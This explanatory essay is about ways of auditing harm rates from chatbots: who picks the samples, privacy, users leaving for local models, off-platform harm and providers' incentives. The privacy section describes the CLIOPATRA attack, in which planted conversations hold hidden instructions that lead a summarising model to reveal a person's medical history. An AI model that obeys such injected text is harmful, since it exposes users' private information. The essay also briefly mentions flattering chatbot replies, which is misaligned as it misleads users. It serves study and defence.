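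| Route | Who chooses the sample | What can stay hidden | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company studies itself | The company | Anything it doesn't study or publish | No new outsiders see data | Lowest, paid by the company |
| Outside questions, company's software | The company, to suit the researchers' design | Excluded customers, redactions and rare events | Outsiders see only totals and descriptions | High for the company, and slow |
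| Vetted access under the DSA | Researchers propose, a regulator approves, the company supplies | Services below the threshold, and data the company lacks or succeeds in protecting | Depends on the terms of access | Applications and secure handling |
| Auditor with legal powers | The auditor | Conversations nobody recorded, or omissions the auditor misses | A few people read some conversations | Highest |
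| Donation by users | Users | Refusals and deleted conversations | Donors consent, but people they mention do not | Recruitment and payment |

Independent auditing is the best of these methods for measuring a rate of harm, because neither the users nor the company can decide which cases count. Donation is a useful supplement for learning what happened after a conversation ended.

### Keeping conversations private

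An auditor's staff would have to read some of users' most intimate messages. Anthropic avoided this in its pilot by releasing only totals and descriptions. It asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them, and the team could not do so in two weeks.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that descriptions can leak private details anyway. It tested an attack on a local copy of Anthropic's tool, using invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and plants conversations that mention the same details so that the software groups them with that person's conversation. The planted text contains hidden instructions that lead the summarising model to reveal the person's illness. The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and almost all the results it marked as successful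 were correct.

Anthropic considers such an attack extremely difficult in practice, because it publishes the period a study covers only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to be picked at random from an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already insert conversations in bulk. They found fewer vulnerable conversations when the dataset was large, which supports Anthropic's view that scale offers some protection. Even so, they don't trust any safeguard without a mathematical guarantee.

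Measuring a rate requires much less information than the tool releases. An auditor could publish a single count and add a small random number to it, so that nobody could tell whether a particular person was included. An error of 20 makes little difference to a count of 1,500 but would obscure a count of 5, so for the rarest harms the auditor would have to use a larger sample or publish a range.

### Users who avoid the logs

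People may stop having risky conversations on a service if they know that such conversations are counted there. They can instead run an openly released model on their own computer, which leaves no record with any provider. Many GPT-4o users said they censored themselves just to avoid being switched to another model.

Suppose 10,000 risky conversations take place on a monitored chatbot and a tenth end in harm. After an audit begins, 3,000 of them move to local models with weaker safeguards, where a fifth end in harm. Harm on the monitored chatbot falls from 1,000 to 700 cases, but the total rises to 1,300. The auditor's figure is accurate for the chatbot, but a minister who used it to measure the country's safety would wrongly conclude that harm had fallen.

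Auditors can limit this effect by sampling conversations from before they announced the study, if the provider still has them. They can also keep their findings separate from the enforcement of account rules, so that no one loses an account because they were sampled. Even then, the findings could lead to a loss that users share. As with an anonymous survey, a user acting alone would barely change the result, and in an audit they would also have to give up conversations they value to do it. A sudden drop in sensitive topics after an announcement would be a warning sign that users had organised.

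Moving to a local model also takes effort and usually means accepting a weaker one. People devoted to a particular companion have the most reason to hide its faults, but they can't move it to a local model. Surveys could estimate how many other people have moved, but couldn't reliably estimate how often those people are harmed.

### Harm that happens elsewhere

Logs record what a chatbot wrote but seldom what the user did next. The log may look the same whether the woman who received the advice about her medication ignored it or ended up in hospital. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations. They regard their figures for harm that had already happened as a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to mention it.

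A rate of dangerous advice is still useful because it can show a risk before anyone is hurt. To measure injuries, researchers would have to start with injured people. They could take a random sample of hospital admissions for self-harm, then ask those patients and similar people who had not been admitted for permission to see their chat logs. If harmful replies were much more common in the patients' logs, chatbots might be contributing to the admissions, though people in crisis may also prompt worse replies. The hospital would know about each injury even if the patient wanted to protect the chatbot, but patients could still refuse to share their logs.

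### Providers that would rather not know

A company can conceal harm without falsifying its logs by defining the event narrowly, choosing a week with few incidents, excluding the riskiest product or not measuring the harm at all. The estimate for self-harm depends heavily on what companies release. The fall in harm per conversation came almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models, and as of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot in that estimate.

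Some companies publish unflattering results. Anthropic staff co-wrote the study showing that users prefer some of the conversations most likely to mislead them. But readers can't tell from one study what a company left unstudied, and the grading was done by Claude, the same company's model. If Claude doesn't detect a kind of flattery when talking to a user, it may also miss it when rating the transcript. Checks by people outside the company or by a competitor's model would help.

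It is easier to remove providers' control over how harm is defined than their control over the data. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that others could apply them to different chatbots. A regulator could require every large provider to apply the same instructions to an equally large random sample of its logs, and have an auditor check the sample and the rating errors. A company that searched its logs carefully would then no longer appear more harmful than a rival that chose not to.
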